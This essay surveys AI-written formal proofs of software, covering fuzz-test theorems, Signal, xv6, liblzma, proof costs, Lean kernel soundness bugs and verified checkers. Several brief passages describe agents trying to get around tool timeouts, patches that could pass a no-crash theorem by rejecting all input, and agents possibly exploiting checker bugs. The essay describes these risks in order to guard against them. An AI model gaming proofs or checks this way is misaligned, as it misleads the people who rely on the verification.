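RAIN adds proofs to projects whose code and specifications already exist. In vericoding, the learned model receives a formal specification and must write both the code and the proof. Bursuc and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with learned models not specially trained for it.

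| Language | Specifications in the benchmark | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The three languages have different problem sets, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Adding a plain-English description made no significant difference. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

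Goedel-Code-Prover's result on the AlgoVeri problems suggests that the low score in Lean soon stopped reflecting what learned models can do there, although those problems are different. Benchmark problems are also short and come with a specification. The four projects below dealt with existing software, most of it written without a proof in mind.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem avoided writing specifications by using existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of random inputs and look for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects. Each project supplies a harness, a short program that passes the input to the library.

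Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how a harness becomes a theorem:

1. A compiler turns the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem to prove. The theorem states that for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally.
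3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program.

The theorem requires the program to end, so it rules out infinite loops as well as crashes. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. For example, one may compress the input, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. A proof that this harness never fails also proves that decompression always restores the original input.

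Claude produced proofs for 239 harnesses from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. One was a buffer overflow in the libexpat library, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Reports differ on the total length of the proofs. Smith and OpenNET give 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion. OpenNET and Lim and colleagues both put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines. At that length, 239 proofs would total 143 million lines, and some longer proofs could easily account for the rest of the 180 million. For the total to reach a billion, the proofs would have to average more than 4 million lines, so 180 million is much more plausible.

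OpenNET also describes two proofs that cover more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved in Verus that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython, Python's standard implementation. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

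The 239 proofs cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to describe formally. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that learned models, guided by human experts, produced a similar proof for an x86 program.

### One way of calling a library

A harness usually calls a library in only one way, so a proof about the harness may miss bugs that affect other callers. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library that reads from a stream of bytes. Its `read` function should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream, but a bug makes it limit each request to the stream's total length.

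On the first read, the stream's total size and the number of bytes left are the same. But suppose a caller reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for another 40. Only 24 remain, but the library copies 40 and so reads 16 bytes past the end. The library's harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, so it never triggers this bug. Claude could correctly prove that the harness never crashes and still miss the bug.

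Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that treat the input as a list of instructions. One pair of bytes might mean "open a stream", and the next "read 40 bytes". The harness skips calls that the library's rules forbid, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash from such a call would be the caller's fault. Every permitted sequence of calls corresponds to some input, so a proof for all inputs would cover every caller that follows the rules.

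They used AI agents to write such harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries for which Anthropic and Theorem had published proofs. On average, the original harnesses called 22.1% of each library's public functions, and the new ones called 89.3%. For cJSON, a library that reads JSON data, the share rose from 6.5% to 100%. The real gap may be smaller, because one call to a large parsing function can run much of a library's riskiest code. Even so, running the new harnesses as ordinary fuzz tests revealed new bugs.

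Lim and colleagues published the new harnesses without proofs, as a challenge. The proofs will be harder because the library keeps its state from one call to the next, and the number of calls has no fixed limit. The prover therefore needs an invariant that holds between calls. For the stream library, it must include the condition that the current position never exceeds the stream's length, which the faulty `read` violates.

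### Signal's encryption code

A proof that a messaging app never crashes would be of little use, because an app that never crashes could still send every message unencrypted. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code agents had proved security properties of code from the messenger Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) say in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that the proofs cover Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

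*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) describes a four-week project in which human experts decided what to prove and AI agents wrote the proofs in Lean. It reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code. Since nobody read most of the rest, the result depends heavily on whether that 1% states the right properties.

The team tested this by putting two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Each time, the agents proved that the resulting program was insecure. This resembles mutation testing but has two advantages. The bugs were real programmers' mistakes, and the agents proved that each version violated the specification. In mutation testing, a failed verification may only mean that the solver timed out. Still, two bugs can test only the parts of the specification that they violate.

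The proof assumes perfect cryptography, meaning that nobody can read an encrypted message without the key. It can therefore rule out mistakes in how the program uses encryption, but not weaknesses in the encryption method itself.

The proof also doesn't cover the whole Signal app. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), DeepMind verified a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's code library. Ganglani's *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (2026) adds that DeepMind did not prove that Signal has no bugs.

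### An operating system kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system that students use. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. They used Claude Code to write the proof.

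Their main theorem describes what appears on the screen. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. This short statement depends on almost everything the kernel does. If the kernel mixed up two programs' memory or mishandled an interrupt, the wrong text could appear. The theorem also covers power failures. If the user saves the word "again" in a file and restarts the computer, a command that searches the file for the letter "a" must find that word.

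The proof is about the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It uses the official formal model of RISC-V processors and the researchers' own formal model of memory, devices and power failures.

The hardest part was concurrency. The formal model has eight processor cores, any of which can act at any moment, and a proof could not go through every possible order of events. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof states which memory and registers a core owns at that point. Other cores can't change what that core owns, so the proof can follow one core at a time. When a core takes a lock, it also takes ownership of the data the lock protects.

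The theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything. A machine that did nothing would therefore satisfy it, just as an infinite loop satisfies partial correctness. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. The theorem also doesn't guarantee confidentiality between programs, which is a hyperproperty.

The work took 102 days, including the time spent developing the method. It exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel. It also exposed a bug in the official formal model of RISC-V and another in the tool that translates that model into Lean.

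The agents needed a lot of direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate layers and specifications. Together, their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. They did not have to inspect the proofs, because Rocq checks them.

### Parts of a compression library

People kept closer control over each step in the project on liblzma, the library behind the compression program xz. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) proved properties of 22 decompression functions and five supporting functions.

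For each function, a person wrote or reviewed a formal model and a contract. The formal model is a short Rocq program that describes what the function should compute. The contract connects the formal model to the C code and states what memory the function may use. The agents then had to prove that the function never makes an invalid memory access and that any result it returns agrees with the formal model. The theorems don't show that the functions terminate.

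Before attempting the largest proof, the team compared the formal model with the real program. They paused the C code at the start and end of each call, copied its data into Rocq and ran the model on the same input. This led to six corrections to the model. Without the comparison, agents might have spent weeks trying to prove a false claim about the code.

Agents could not change definitions, theorem statements or contracts. If an agent couldn't prove a goal as stated, it had to explain why and propose a correction for a person to approve.

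One such case concerned the decoder for LZMA2, a compression format. LZMA2 data comes in chunks, some compressed and others that the decoder only has to copy. An agent needed to rule out a state in which the decoder was about to copy a chunk while an inner decoder was only partly set up, but the loop invariant allowed this state. The agent argued from the C code that the program could never reach it, and proposed an extra condition to exclude it. After a person approved the change, agents proved the new condition at nine places in the code.

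The team also had to stop agents from breaking the rules by mistake. Scripts kept them from opening huge generated files that would fill their working memory. Some agents mistook a timeout for a fault in the tools and tried to get around it, so the team used another script to remind them that the proof itself needed work.

The project's largest proof, for the function `lzma_decode`, took 70 days and 1,595 agent sessions. The function has 338 lines of C, but expanding the shorthand in the code brings it to 1,934 before the proof starts. Shlyakhtun and colleagues first rewrote part of the function because their verification tool couldn't handle a loop that the program enters at different points. They have not shown that the two versions behave the same, so the result does not yet apply to the original library. The theorems also assume that the functions for reserving and releasing memory work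 correctly.

The work exposed one fault in liblzma. The library lets a caller pass a null pointer when there is no data, but the decoder then adds 0 to that pointer and later subtracts one null pointer from another. The C standard used in the project leaves both operations undefined, so a compiler may do anything with them. The precondition of `lzma_decode` excludes this case, so the theorem doesn't cover every call that the library allows.

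### Size and cost

The new proofs are much longer than older ones relative to the code they verify. The table includes seL4, an operating-system kernel that people verified before learned models could help.

| Program | Code | Proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 165,000 to 200,000 lines | About 19 to 23 per line of C |
| A typical fuzz-test program | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 lines | About 33 per instruction |
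| xv6 | 6,657 lines, or 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million lines | About 240 per line of code, or 183 per instruction |
| `lzma_decode` | 338 lines of C | 183,268 lines | About 542 per line of C |

The higher figure for seL4 comes from *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The xv6 ratios are somewhat too high, because the proof also covers several programs that run on the kernel.

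The proofs are long partly because reasoning about machine instructions takes more steps than reasoning about C, and partly because agents repeat themselves. In the separate proof files for `lzma_decode`, about 42% of the lines belonged to blocks that appeared word for word in more than one file. One argument about the decoder's state appeared 63 times; someone writing by hand would probably have turned it into a lemma. The repetition doesn't make the proof less reliable, but it may make checking slower. Some files in the project took hours and up to 20 GB of memory to check.

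The length of a proof also depends on what is counted. Kohli and Chaudhuri give over three million lines for Signal, while EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million. The liblzma project has about 1.04 million lines of Rocq, excluding comments and the translated C code, but 775,768 of them are generated statements of goals rather than proofs. A similar difference in counting could explain the two Signal figures, although nothing published so far confirms this.

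The human labour needed for verification has fallen sharply. Lim and colleagues put the verification of seL4 at about twenty person-years. If the xv6 paper's two authors had both worked on all 102 days, the total would be about seven person-months. The two systems and theorems differ too much for an exact comparison, but those differences don't easily explain so large a gap. Shlyakhtun and colleagues lacked the records to work out the human hours or the cost of the agents for liblzma, so it can't be compared in this way.

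Zhou and colleagues report how many tokens (pieces of text a few characters long) their system, RAIN, used per theorem. The average was 3.05 million, but the median was only 403,000, so a few hard theorems account for most of the total. RAIN proved 91% of its sample. ReCent-Prover, an earlier system, proved 69% of a similar sample using 66,700 tokens per theorem on average. That token count doesn't include building ReCent-Prover's database, and the two systems used different learned models. Still, part of the improvement probably came from letting the learned model read more and try more often.

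These extra tokens can be very cheap. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, RAIN cost about 1.4 cents per theorem on average, and 89.8% of its attempts succeeded. With GPT-5.4, it cost about 52 cents per theorem, 36 times as much, and 92.7% succeeded. The averages cover slightly different sets of theorems. For theorems of this difficulty, it makes sense to try the cheap model first and send only the failures to the expensive one, because Rocq identifies the failures.

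Proving whole programs takes far more tokens. If a line of Rocq takes ten tokens, the 180 million lines of the fuzz-test proofs come to 1.8 billion, not counting the code, error messages and failed attempts that the agents also had to read. Lim and colleagues list reducing token use among the improvements that the method still needs. A proof about a compiled program applies only to that exact version, so agents have to repair it after an update. They can do so with few tokens only if most of the proof still works.

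### Which human decisions were necessary

None of the four teams had to read the finished proofs. We can see which of their other decisions agents could have made alone by asking what would have happened if each one had been wrong.

| Decision | Who made it | What could happen if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate specifications for xv6 | The researchers, with agents | The main proof fails |
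| The main theorem for xv6 | The researchers | Rocq accepts a theorem that promises too little |
| Security properties for Signal | DeepMind's experts | Lean accepts a proof about insecure code |
| Contracts for liblzma | The reviewers | Rocq accepts a theorem that promises too little |
| Ways of calling the 123 libraries | The developers who wrote the fuzz tests | Rocq accepts a library that crashes for other callers |
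| Patches to the 123 libraries | Claude, with an audit of every patch | Rocq accepts a library that no longer does its job |

Agents could safely have made only the decision in the first row. The intermediate specifications for xv6 don't appear in the main theorem, so nobody who relies on the theorem has to know about them. If one is wrong, either the kernel code doesn't meet it or the next step of the proof doesn't follow from it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to work on them because the agents could not yet do this work well enough alone. A better learned model could take it over without making the result less reliable.

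The liblzma project proved a separate theorem for each function and no main theorem about the whole decoder, so each contract is part of a final result, even though most of them describe functions deep inside the library. If agents proved a theorem about the whole decoder, the inner contracts would become intermediate steps that Rocq checks, and people would have to review only the outer contract and any definitions it uses.

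The extra condition in the LZMA2 decoder's invariant needs no human approval if it appears only in a loop invariant, because Rocq would reject the proof if the condition were wrong. But the decoder can stop partway through its input and resume in a later call, so the condition may also have to hold when a call begins. That would make it part of the precondition, and a person would have to approve it, because an extra precondition weakens the theorem and Rocq doesn't warn about that.

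The team seems to have had little to decide for the fuzz tests, because "the program doesn't crash" means much the same for every library. The people who wrote the harnesses had already made the important choices, which were what functions to call and in what order. They were writing tests, and a test harness is still valuable if it covers one common use. Used as specifications, these harnesses leave out much of what other callers do.

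The patches need more care than the proofs. The easiest way to stop a library from crashing is to make it reject every input, which would also make the no-crash theorem true. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalized patches and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. If Claude can prove that a patch changes the result only for inputs that used to cause a crash, a reviewer can ignore all other inputs. But somebody still has to decide how the library should handle the affected inputs, for example, whether to report an error or process as much of the input as it can.

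In other work, people have left nearly all of these decisions to the learned model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software library in Lean. Claude proposed 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. A developer can confirm a reported bug by running the program on an input that triggers it, even if nobody has reviewed the specification that led Claude to it. If Claude reports no more bugs, the developer has no such test and has to read the specification to find out what the proofs cover.

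## What an accepted proof still rests on

Even with the right specification, a checked proof may not hold for the program that runs. For example, Claude wrote a description of the code in Boris Cherny's library in Lean, and the proofs are about that description. If Claude had overlooked an error path, Lean would still have accepted the proofs. The result also depends on Lean, which has had bugs.

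### When the formal model differs from the program

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range. Many programs compute the middle as (low + high)/2. In a formal model whose integers have no upper limit, the result always lies between low and high, and the search is easy to prove correct. The proof is valid for that model, but it doesn't cover a C program that uses 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 2 billion, their sum doesn't fit, and the program may look for the middle at a negative position.

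Some differences between the program and its formal model are harmless. Suppose we want to prove that something bad never happens. If the formal model can do everything the program can do and more, the proof still covers the program, although the extra behaviour may make the proof harder to find. But if the program can do something that the formal model can't, the proof doesn't cover that behaviour.

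*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learned models can write accurate formal models of existing software, a job that takes experts months or years. Its eleven systems range from small locks in the operating system Asterinas to the 5,360 lines of code that ZooKeeper, a coordination service, uses to elect a leader among its servers. The learned models had to describe each system in TLA+, a language for systems whose parts run at the same time. TLA+ users call such a description a specification, but it is a formal model because it states what the system does rather than what it should do.

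The benchmark applies four checks. The scores come from the team's 2026 rerun of it on newer learned models, reported in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*.

| Check | What it tests | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the text is valid TLA+ | Near 100% for most |
| Runtime | Whether a tool can explore the states it describes without errors | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | Whether it matches recorded runs of the real system | About 46% on average |
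| Invariants | Whether it obeys the system's rules, such as "at most one thread holds the lock" | About 41% on average |

The team's interest in conformance came from asking Claude to describe Etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude's answer was valid TLA+ and ran without errors, but it was essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained very little about how Etcd works.

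To measure conformance, the team adds logging to the real code, runs it, and splits the log into single steps. Each step records the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. A tool then checks whether the same action in the formal model can lead from the first state to the second.

In ZooKeeper, for example, servers send each other votes. If a server changes its vote, the code overwrites the old one. A formal model written by Claude Sonnet kept both, which is how many textbooks describe voting. After a change, the log has one vote and the formal model has two, so the step fails the test. The formal model could later count a vote that the server had withdrawn.

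In the same formal model, a server ignored any message from a later election round than its own. The real code moves the server to the later round and then processes the message, which happens in every election. This is the more dangerous error, because a proof about the formal model would not cover anything ZooKeeper does after such a message.

These scores are for learned models working without special tools. According to SIGOPS, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are already good at this task, and Specula, an agent the same team is developing, gets full marks for conformance and invariants on all the current tasks. The low averages therefore don't reflect a lasting limit. But full marks show only that the formal model agrees with the recorded runs. In one experiment, the code for one way of taking a lock never ran, so the log contained no steps to test it with. The benchmark also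 covers a narrow range of systems. *SysMoBench* (2026), a blog review of the benchmark, points out that most of its distributed systems solve variants of one problem, getting servers to agree.

### Connecting the proof to the program

A more reliable way to obtain a formal model is to translate the code by fixed rules, based on a precise definition of what each construct in the language does. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, prefer this to translation by a learned model. If a rule is wrong, fixing it removes the error from every program's translation. When a learned model makes a mistake, someone has to find and fix it in that translation, and the next one may contain another.

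The translator can also be proved correct by showing that it translates each construct correctly, then extending this to whole programs by induction on their structure. Xavier Leroy's C compiler, CompCert, has a proof of this kind. Where no such translator exists, running the program and the formal model on the same random inputs will catch some mistakes with little effort, as it did for liblzma.

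A proof about source code still relies on the compiler, which may turn correct code into a faulty program. The fuzz-test, Signal and xv6 projects avoided relying on the compiler by proving theorems about the compiled machine instructions. Keles adds that with this approach, one formal model of a processor works for every programming language, whereas source-level proofs need a model of each language.

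| Source of the formal model | What leaves the trusted base | What stays in it |
|---|---|---|
| A learned model reads the code | Nothing | The learned model's reading, the compiler, the hardware |
| A tool translates the code by fixed rules | The learned model's reading | The definition of the language, the tool unless it has a proof, the compiler, the hardware |
| A tool takes the compiled program | The compiler and the definition of the source language | The formal models of the processor and the operating system, the hardware |
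| The program is itself written in Lean | Any translation into Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime, the hardware |

The formal model of the processor can also be wrong. The xv6 project found a bug in the official RISC-V model. Even a model that matches the processor's manual may omit something real processors do. *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown. These attacks exploit the way processors start work on instructions before it is certain that the program will reach them. If the program doesn't reach them, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its fast memory from which an attacker can reconstruct secrets. Formal models that omitted this early work gave no protection against the attacks.

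### The bugs in lean-zip

The last row of the table describes lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, who works at the organization that develops Lean, had Claude write it with minimal guidance. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), Claude first wrote a readable Lean program, ran it on the original library's tests, and then proved theorems about the program. A faster version, with a proof that it gives the same results, was still in progress.

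The main theorem states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. The gigabyte limit comes from the fuel that Claude used in the proof. The tests were still useful, because a compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the result. Its author removed the theorems and the documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code had proofs, and gave the rest to another Claude agent. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which made about 105.8 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it did find two bugs:

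- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, could reserve far too little memory when a program requested an enormous array. The program could then write past the end of the reserved memory. Every version of Lean to that date had this bug.
- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files believed whatever size a file claimed for its contents. A file of 156 bytes could claim to hold several exabytes, and the program would crash when it ran out of memory.

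Both bugs were outside what Claude had proved. One was in the archive reader, which no theorem covered, and the other was in the Lean runtime, which theorems about Lean programs do not cover. The article cites a 2011 study of C compilers with a similar result, in which testers found bugs in the unproved part of CompCert but none in its verified optimizations.

The proofs only partly explain the clean result elsewhere. The fuzzing mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs. The main theorem rules out wrong answers, many of which this kind of testing would have missed.

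### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which every other claim follows, and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

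*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the bug to a missing check in the kernel, the program that implements Lean's logic. The logic itself was sound. For certain complicated definitions of data types, the kernel constructs a simpler definition and checks that instead. This step could drop part of the original, which the kernel then never checked. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the mistake, so the disproof had to pass the definition to the kernel directly.

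Nanoda did check the part of the disproof that Lean's kernel ignored, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Only an outdated version of nanoda had this bug, which Bailey's project had fixed a week before the report about Lean's kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the learned model had seen the report about nanoda.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's method. Using separate checkers therefore adds protection only to the extent that their authors made different mistakes.

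Bugs outside the kernel can also make a false proof look right. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean displaying check marks next to a nonsensical short proof. The cause was a bug in a low-level function that cuts up strings. The company had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

### Smaller kernels or more checkers

Paulson concluded that Lean's kernel does too much. Set theory and simple type theory, the logic behind the HOL family of proof assistants, start from a few principles. Their users derive data types and recursive functions from these principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in that work can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean and Rocq build such features into the kernel, and several of their bugs have come from those features.

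Paulson also objects to storing proofs so that other checkers can read them. In a design that Robin Milner invented in the 1970s, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the kernel's rules of inference can create anything of that type. Once a theorem exists, nobody needs to keep its proof. Paulson likens stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that won't start when the first car breaks down. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

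Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialized in security and found several more mistakes. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had relied on a false theorem because of these mistakes, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses.

The postmortem's main argument for stored proofs is that they help protect against deliberate cheating. Some Lean users had proposed restricting the facilities that let a program pass definitions straight to the kernel, but an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. A checker running as a separate process, out of the attacker's reach, can check a stored proof. In Milner's design, the code that builds the proof runs in the same program as the kernel, so the programming language has to prevent tampering.

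Both arguments can be right. A smaller kernel has fewer places for accidental mistakes, and a separate process protects against hostile code whatever the kernel's size. The separate process matters more when nobody has read the code that builds the proof. So far the danger from learned models seems mostly potential. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

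### Checkers with proofs of their own

Joachim Breitner, who helps develop Lean, wanted a checker that could not have such bugs. On 30 July he asked Claude for one that would justify each of its steps in set theory. Every Lean expression would stand for a set. When the checker simplified an expression, it would prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. When it determined that an expression had a certain type, it would prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set. This worked for a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra proofs made the checker too slow.

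A tool built as a by-product turned out to be more useful. It takes any of Lean's data-type definitions and builds an equivalent from five basic types, with proofs that the equivalent behaves as it should. This is much like the derivation Paulson recommends, although it came later and in a separate program.

By October, Breitner had con-leche, a checker written in Lean with a proof that covers every run. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under his close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean would include con-leche. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there are sets that fit all of them. Since no sets can fit a false statement such as 0 = 1, con-leche never accepts a proof of such a statement. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

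Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime, like the one the lean-zip tests found. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof would be very unlikely to pass both. Lean users can now run their proofs through the official kernel and four others with one command.

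The reasoning is circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof contained a mistake that happened to fit the bug. Anyone who worries about this can check the proof with nanoda. Mathematicians used con-leche almost immediately to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why a checker's proof has to assume something

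Suppose a checker implements a system of axioms and rules, T, and accepts every valid proof in T. Then a proof that the checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1 also shows that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case the proof is worthless. A useful proof that the checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1 must therefore assume something that T cannot prove.

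Con-leche's proof is written in Lean, so it needs an assumption from outside Lean, namely that the set theory from which it takes its sets is consistent. In Mario Carneiro's work, on which the proof builds, that theory is ZFC (the ZF axioms and the axiom of choice) with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite number so large that the sets built up below it satisfy all the ZFC axioms. If even one exists, ZFC is consistent, so assuming one goes beyond ZFC. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, finds it reassuring that mathematicians can translate set theory into type theory, and type theory back into set theory with such cardinals.

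Lean can prove the consistency of weaker systems. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that Lean's type theory proves ZF consistent with only one added assumption, that every statement is either true or false. Logicians had expected Lean to lose much of its strength without an axiom of choice. Because Lean can prove ZF consistent, it can also prove that the 215-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF runs forever, which ZF cannot prove.

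This should not persuade anyone who doubts ZF. If ZF contained a contradiction, the machine would stop when it found one, and Lean could prove that the machine stops by following the run. Lean would then have proved both that the machine stops and that it doesn't, so Lean would be inconsistent as well.

We also want more from a checker than consistency. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "ZF is inconsistent". A checker for this new system would never accept a proof of 0 = 1, but it would accept a proof that the 215-state machine stops, which is false. Bresolin and Mamino use a similar example in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* to explain why they wanted a stronger result. They proved that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.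 "This program stops on every input" is such a statement. Anyone who believes what that set theory proves about numbers can therefore believe what Lean proves about programs, provided the checker follows Lean's rules.

### Four questions about an AI-written proof

In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, set out four questions to ask before believing that an AI-written Lean proof establishes a theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four.

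**"Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?"** In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Comparing the two statements sometimes takes a lot of work. To understand the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom's AI system proved, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system could prove it. This is reasonable here, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false. A successful proof would be poor evidence that a program's specification is right, because many mistakes in a specification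 make the proof easier.

Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own computer, but it ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary programs, including ones that delete files.

The code may not prove the theorem as stated. It may use `sorry`, add an axiom, or change what a symbol in the statement means. Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from an untrusted source. The reviewer puts the intended statement in a separate file. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, has the kernel check it outside the sandbox, and then confirms that it proves the reviewer's statement. Lean's documentation says this helps only if that statement is right and the sandbox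 is secure.

If a current version of a separately written checker also accepts the proof, that is good evidence that the code does not exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel.

A proof about software also depends on whether the formal model matches the program people will run, a question mathematicians don't face. It also helps to ask which proofs the developers completed. Symbolic Software (2026), in a dispute with the developers of a library for the encryption standard ML-KEM, reported that the library's status page listed one part as verified, but the build settings made the verifier assume, without proof, that this part matched its specification. The specification had contained an error since August 2024, and the verifier never checked the code against it.

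### Whether to call software "formally verified"

Keles argues that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" as soon as possible and instead say which properties of which program have been proved and what the proof assumes.

Keles thinks the phrase "formally verified" used to be informative because the proofs took so much work. When researchers said that seL4 or CompCert was formally verified, others could assume that the theorems were worth proving. The researchers had staked years of work and their reputations on them, reviewers had read them, and other teams had built on the results. Even so, those systems had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than such readers can examine, so the phrase no longer shows that anyone has thought about the theorem.

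He trusts bug reports more, because any developer can reproduce them, whereas one mistake in a definition, the formal model or the checker can undermine a whole proof. He also doubts that the phrase makes sense for user-facing software. Correct behaviour is fairly clear for a database, but for a user interface it depends partly on taste.

Keles is optimistic about the proofs themselves and notes that practice is already changing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both stated the limits of their results when they announced them. A short label that covers both seL4 and a theorem that nobody has read doesn't help customers choose, even if most of them would not read a list of assumptions.

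The longer description of lean-zip would be something like "For data under a gigabyte, decompressing what lean-zip has compressed returns the original, provided that Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime work correctly." This lists the runtime as an assumption and doesn't mention the archive reader. The bugs were in the runtime and the archive reader, so a tester who had read this description would have known to look there.

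## What this means for proposals to build provably safe AI

The longer description of lean-zip names one program, one property and a few assumptions. Some researchers want similar guarantees about what AI systems do in the world, as well as about the code they write.

### Proof-carrying code

The proposals build on proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula published in 1997. It lets a computer run a stranger's program without trusting the stranger. The computer's owner sets a policy, for example that a program may read only the n cells of its own array A. Then:

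1. The program's author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy.
2. The owner's computer generates the verification conditions itself, from the policy and the program it received.
3. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes these conditions.
4. The computer runs the program if the check succeeds and refuses it otherwise.

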